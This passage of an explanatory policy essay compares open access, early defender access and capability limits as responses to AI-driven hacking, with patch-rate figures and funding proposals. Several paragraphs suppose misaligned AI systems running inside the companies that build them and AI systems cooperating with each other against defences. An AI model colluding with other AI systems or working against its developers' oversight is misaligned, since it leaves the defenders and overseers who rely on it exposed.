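Narayanan and Kapoor want to make strong AI widely available to defenders, promote competition and prepare society to recover from successful attacks. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on rules for the companies that build the most capable systems and on international treaties, including agreements to slow down. The table compares these approaches with Anthropic's.

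| Policy | How it could help | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to strong models | More people can find and repair flaws, using a variety of models | Attackers get the models too, and repairs take time |
| Early access for selected defenders | Important software gets a head start | The head start is short, and smaller organisations may miss out |
| Limits on the most capable systems | People get more time to improve defences and alignment | Governments have to agree on the limits and enforce them, and defenders wait longer for better tools |

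In August 2026 Anthropic widened access to its models' abilities when it began letting business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5. Customers received the results but not direct access to the model (The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026)). Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. It says it intends to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

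A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. The best open models trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months. If organisations installed fixes in the 30-day pattern above, about 6% would still be exposed four months after a patch's release, and fewer than 1% after seven months. But in early November, about seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no patch.

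Restricting public access would also do little about a misaligned system inside the company that built it. Reducing that danger would require limits on what companies train and how they use their own systems, which is a good reason to prefer the AI Futures Project's rules for companies over a ban on open models alone.

The possibility that AI systems could cooperate with each other gives some support to both policies. If nearly all AI systems are likely to be misaligned, there is a case for limiting access, because wide access could put untrustworthy systems in charge of more defences. If misalignment varies between developers, there is a case for the competition that Narayanan and Kapoor want, because a world with many developers is safer than one where copies of a single model run everything. Nobody yet knows how closely related the failures of different models would be.

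Both sides could support paying to fix more software flaws. After recent flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argued that fixes are only a start and that open-source security requires sustained investment. Paying maintainers to work through the backlog of unfixed flaws would help defend against both criminals and misaligned AI, without restricting anyone's freedom to build or use AI.
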